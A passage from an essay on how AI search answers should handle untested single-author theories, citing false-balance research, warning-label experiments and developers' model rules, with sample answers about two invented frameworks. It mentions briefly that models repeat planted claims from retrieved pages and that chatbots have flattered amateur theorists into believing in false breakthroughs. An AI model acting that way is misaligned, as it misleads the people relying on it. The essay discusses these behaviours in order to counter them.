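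Gradowski's *Fringe Theories* (2026) supports the complainants more generally. It proposes a definition of "fringe" that is neutral about whether a theory is true, and argues that intolerance of such theories has delayed important research. But readers may not hear the word as neutral, even when it is defined that way. An AI answer would do better to describe the situation directly, for example by saying that one person developed the theory and nobody else has tested it.

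### False balance in the news

Journalists can mislead by giving a minority view too much space as well as too little. In 2011, the BBC Trust, which then governed the BBC, published a review of the broadcaster's science coverage by the geneticist Steve Jones. He generally praised the quality of the coverage, but according to Chemistry World's *The BBC Trust's review of the corporation's science reporting*, he warned that an "over-rigid" application of the impartiality rules sometimes gave "undue attention to marginal opinion".

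Jones called the BBC's climate coverage a "microcosm of false balance", according to Carbon Brief's *A quick audit of due weight in the BBC's coverage*. Some reports gave the impression of two equally valid views on whether the climate was changing, despite overwhelming evidence that it was. He recommended giving views due weight instead. The BBC announced that it would appoint a science editor, but three years later Jones complained that it was still making the same mistakes, as Ponsford (2014) reports in *BBC News sticking two fingers up to management*.

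American newspapers had the same problem. *Balance as Bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) examined 636 articles on global warming from four leading newspapers between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to the warming and the view that natural changes alone explained it.

Readers may not correct for this even when they have the numbers. Koehler (2016) showed people how many experts were on each side of various questions. Participants who also read one comment from each side saw the experts as more evenly divided than those who saw only the counts. An answer that pairs a quotation from F's author with one from a textbook could have the same effect, even if it mentions that the theory has a single supporter.

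Google's guidelines for search raters avoid some of this by having them judge how well a page meets the searcher's need separately from the page's quality. The raters are outside workers who score sample results so that Google can evaluate its ranking systems. To judge quality, they look for independent opinions of the site and its author, and don't rely on the site's claims about itself. The standards are stricter for topics that could harm people's health, finances or safety.

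The guidelines also say that small websites often have no reputation a rater can find, and they don't count this as a fault. But a rater only has to give a score, while a model that retrieves F also has to explain to a reader what the lack of outside comment means.

### Rules for a model that has to answer

AI developers' written rules address balance more directly than they address obscure sources. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a rulebook in which models follow a chain of instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. The company does not want to impose its own view of what is good for society. An earlier version of the rulebook had a section called "Seek the truth together", which OpenAI summarised as avoiding an agenda and "defaulting to objectivity".

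That version included a rule to "Assume an objective point of view", which thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists as one that users can override. Under this rule, the model should explain how much support each view has and divide its attention accordingly, much like due weight. A user could still ask for the best case for F, and the model could write it as an exercise. The Model Spec also says that the model should not follow instructions in web pages, but a page without hidden instructions can still be wrong.

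Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models asks for scepticism towards unreliable websites. It favours balance on contested questions but rules out "false balance". It also says that seeking the truth can mean disagreeing with experts, and it asks Claude to examine speculative ideas critically instead of offering "empty validation". An answer can follow these principles and take G's measurement seriously while criticising F. Neither company's rules include a procedure for counting independent sources, so a developer would have to add one.

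A model can also offer a new refutation, which Wikipedia's editors can't do, however simple the refutation is, because the encyclopedia bans original research. On the 2023 noticeboard, one editor compared the difficulty to a hypothetical case in which a few researchers worked on perpetual motion and everyone else ignored them. Every textbook would imply that their machines were impossible, but editors might find no source that directly said so.

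A model can draw that conclusion itself. It should label the reasoning as its own and show enough of it for the reader to check, because its arithmetic or its reading of the theory may be wrong.

### Do warnings change what readers believe?

Models often repeat planted claims without any warning, but a warning helps only if readers notice it. Most of the evidence on warnings comes from experiments with news headlines. Martel and Rand (2024), in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, ran 21 experiments with 14,133 Americans. Warning labels reduced belief in false headlines by about 28% and willingness to share them by about 25%.

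Labelling some claims can also change how readers judge the unlabelled ones. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which people were willing to share 30% of false headlines when none were labelled. When some were labelled, the figures were 16% for labelled false headlines and 36% for unlabelled ones, perhaps because people assumed the unlabelled headlines had been checked. An answer that warned readers about sorvic drag but described "helic tension", another of F's invented quantities, without comment could make helic tension look established.

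*Real Solutions for Fake News?* (Clayton et al., 2020) found that a general warning about misleading articles lowered belief in true headlines as well as false ones. A standard notice that AI can make mistakes might similarly lead readers to discount G's measurement along with F's claims. The warning should therefore state what is missing, such as a test by anyone other than the author.

The way an answer expresses uncertainty also matters. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, asked 404 people medical questions and gave some of them answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers expressed uncertainty in the first person, participants agreed with the system less often and gave more correct answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

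None of these experiments used an untested theory by a lone author. The best outcome for G would be a reader who stays uncertain and knows why, which is harder to measure than lower belief in a false headline.

### Sample answers about F

These answers use the invented details given earlier. They put the theory's status near the beginning, because many people read only the first lines of a search answer, and use the first person for the limits of the search. For the question "What is F?", a model could write:

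> Framework F is one author's theory that a process called "sorvic drag" slows everything that rotates, in addition to ordinary friction. I found 40 documents on the theory, all by this author and all in a repository that doesn't review papers. One paper by someone else mentions F but doesn't test it. I can't see unpublished work, and I may have missed papers that describe the idea in other words.

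The answer explains the coined term in ordinary language. An editor on a Wikipedia talk page gave similar advice about articles on fringe ideas, noting that their proponents often use arcane vocabulary. The answer does not criticise each claim in turn, since this user asked only what F is.

"Is F true?" needs a more direct reply:

> Probably not, at least in its current form. The author's figures imply that the day gets about 13 minutes longer every year, but ancient eclipse records show that it lengthens by about two thousandths of a second per century. This comparison is my own, and I found no physicist who has assessed the theory. The author tested a spinning disc and saw no extra slowing, then suggested that nearby instruments suppress the effect. I read only some of the 40 documents, so I may have missed a version that avoids these problems.

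This answer gives a reason readers can check and doesn't claim that scientists have rejected F. If the model had found no conflict with known measurements, it should have said only that nobody else had tested the theory and that it had found no good reason to believe it.

Suppose another user asks, "Why does a spinning disc slow down?", and the search happens to return two of F's documents. The answer should leave them out:

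> Your disc slows down mostly because friction in the bearing and air resistance produce torques that oppose its rotation. A metal disc near a magnet also slows down because the magnetic field creates electric currents in it. These effects are well tested, but I can't tell which one matters most without knowing more about your disc.

This applies one-way linking to an AI answer. Mentioning F here, even to criticise it, would suggest that physicists consider it a possible explanation. If the user then asked about sorvic drag by name, the model could give the first answer.

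The fourth question comes from F's author, who asks for an honest assessment. Chatbots have encouraged some amateur theorists to believe in breakthroughs that weren't real, but dismissing the author as a crank would not help either. The model could write:

> I don't think the theory works as written. The units in your equation T = smω don't balance if s is a pure number. If you give s its own units, you need a way to measure it, and your documents don't yet provide one because they define sorvic drag and helic tension in terms of each other. Your predicted slowing also conflicts with records of the Earth's rotation. If instruments suppress the effect, you would need to specify a situation in which they don't and predict a numerical result that ordinary friction can't explain. I suggest publishing that prediction before anyone runs the test, then asking an independent laboratory to try it.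 I found no outside assessment of your work and read only part of it, so I'd like to see any other document that answers these points. My comments don't replace a review by a physicist who studies rotating systems.

These criticisms concern the equation and the evidence, so the author can correct the work or show that the model misread it. The reply leaves out the author's qualifications because they don't affect whether the units balance.

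### Sample answers about G

A model that used the same cautious template for every lone author would hide the most important fact about G. To "What is G?", it could reply:

> Framework G is one author's theory that agrees with standard physics except at very low temperatures, where it predicts an additional effect. An independent laboratory measured the effect and got the value the author predicted. The author wrote the other 40 documents I found. I found no tests of the prediction by a second laboratory, though there may be results that aren't online yet.

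The laboratory's measurement appears in the answer before the number of documents because due weight depends on independent sources. The measurement gets a full sentence even though it is in only one of the 41 documents.

"Is G true?" has no simple answer:

> It isn't settled, but there is real evidence for it. The author published a specific prediction of an effect that the standard theory had ruled out, and a laboratory confirmed it a year later. The measurement could still be wrong, or another new theory might explain the effect. I couldn't find out who calibrated the laboratory's instrument, which matters if the author was involved. The result supports only the low-temperature prediction, and I found no outside test of G's other claims.

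The answer doesn't give a probability, because the earlier estimates for G varied so much with their assumptions that a single figure would look more precise than the evidence allows. If G concerned a medical treatment, the answer should also advise against replacing a proven treatment because of a single result.
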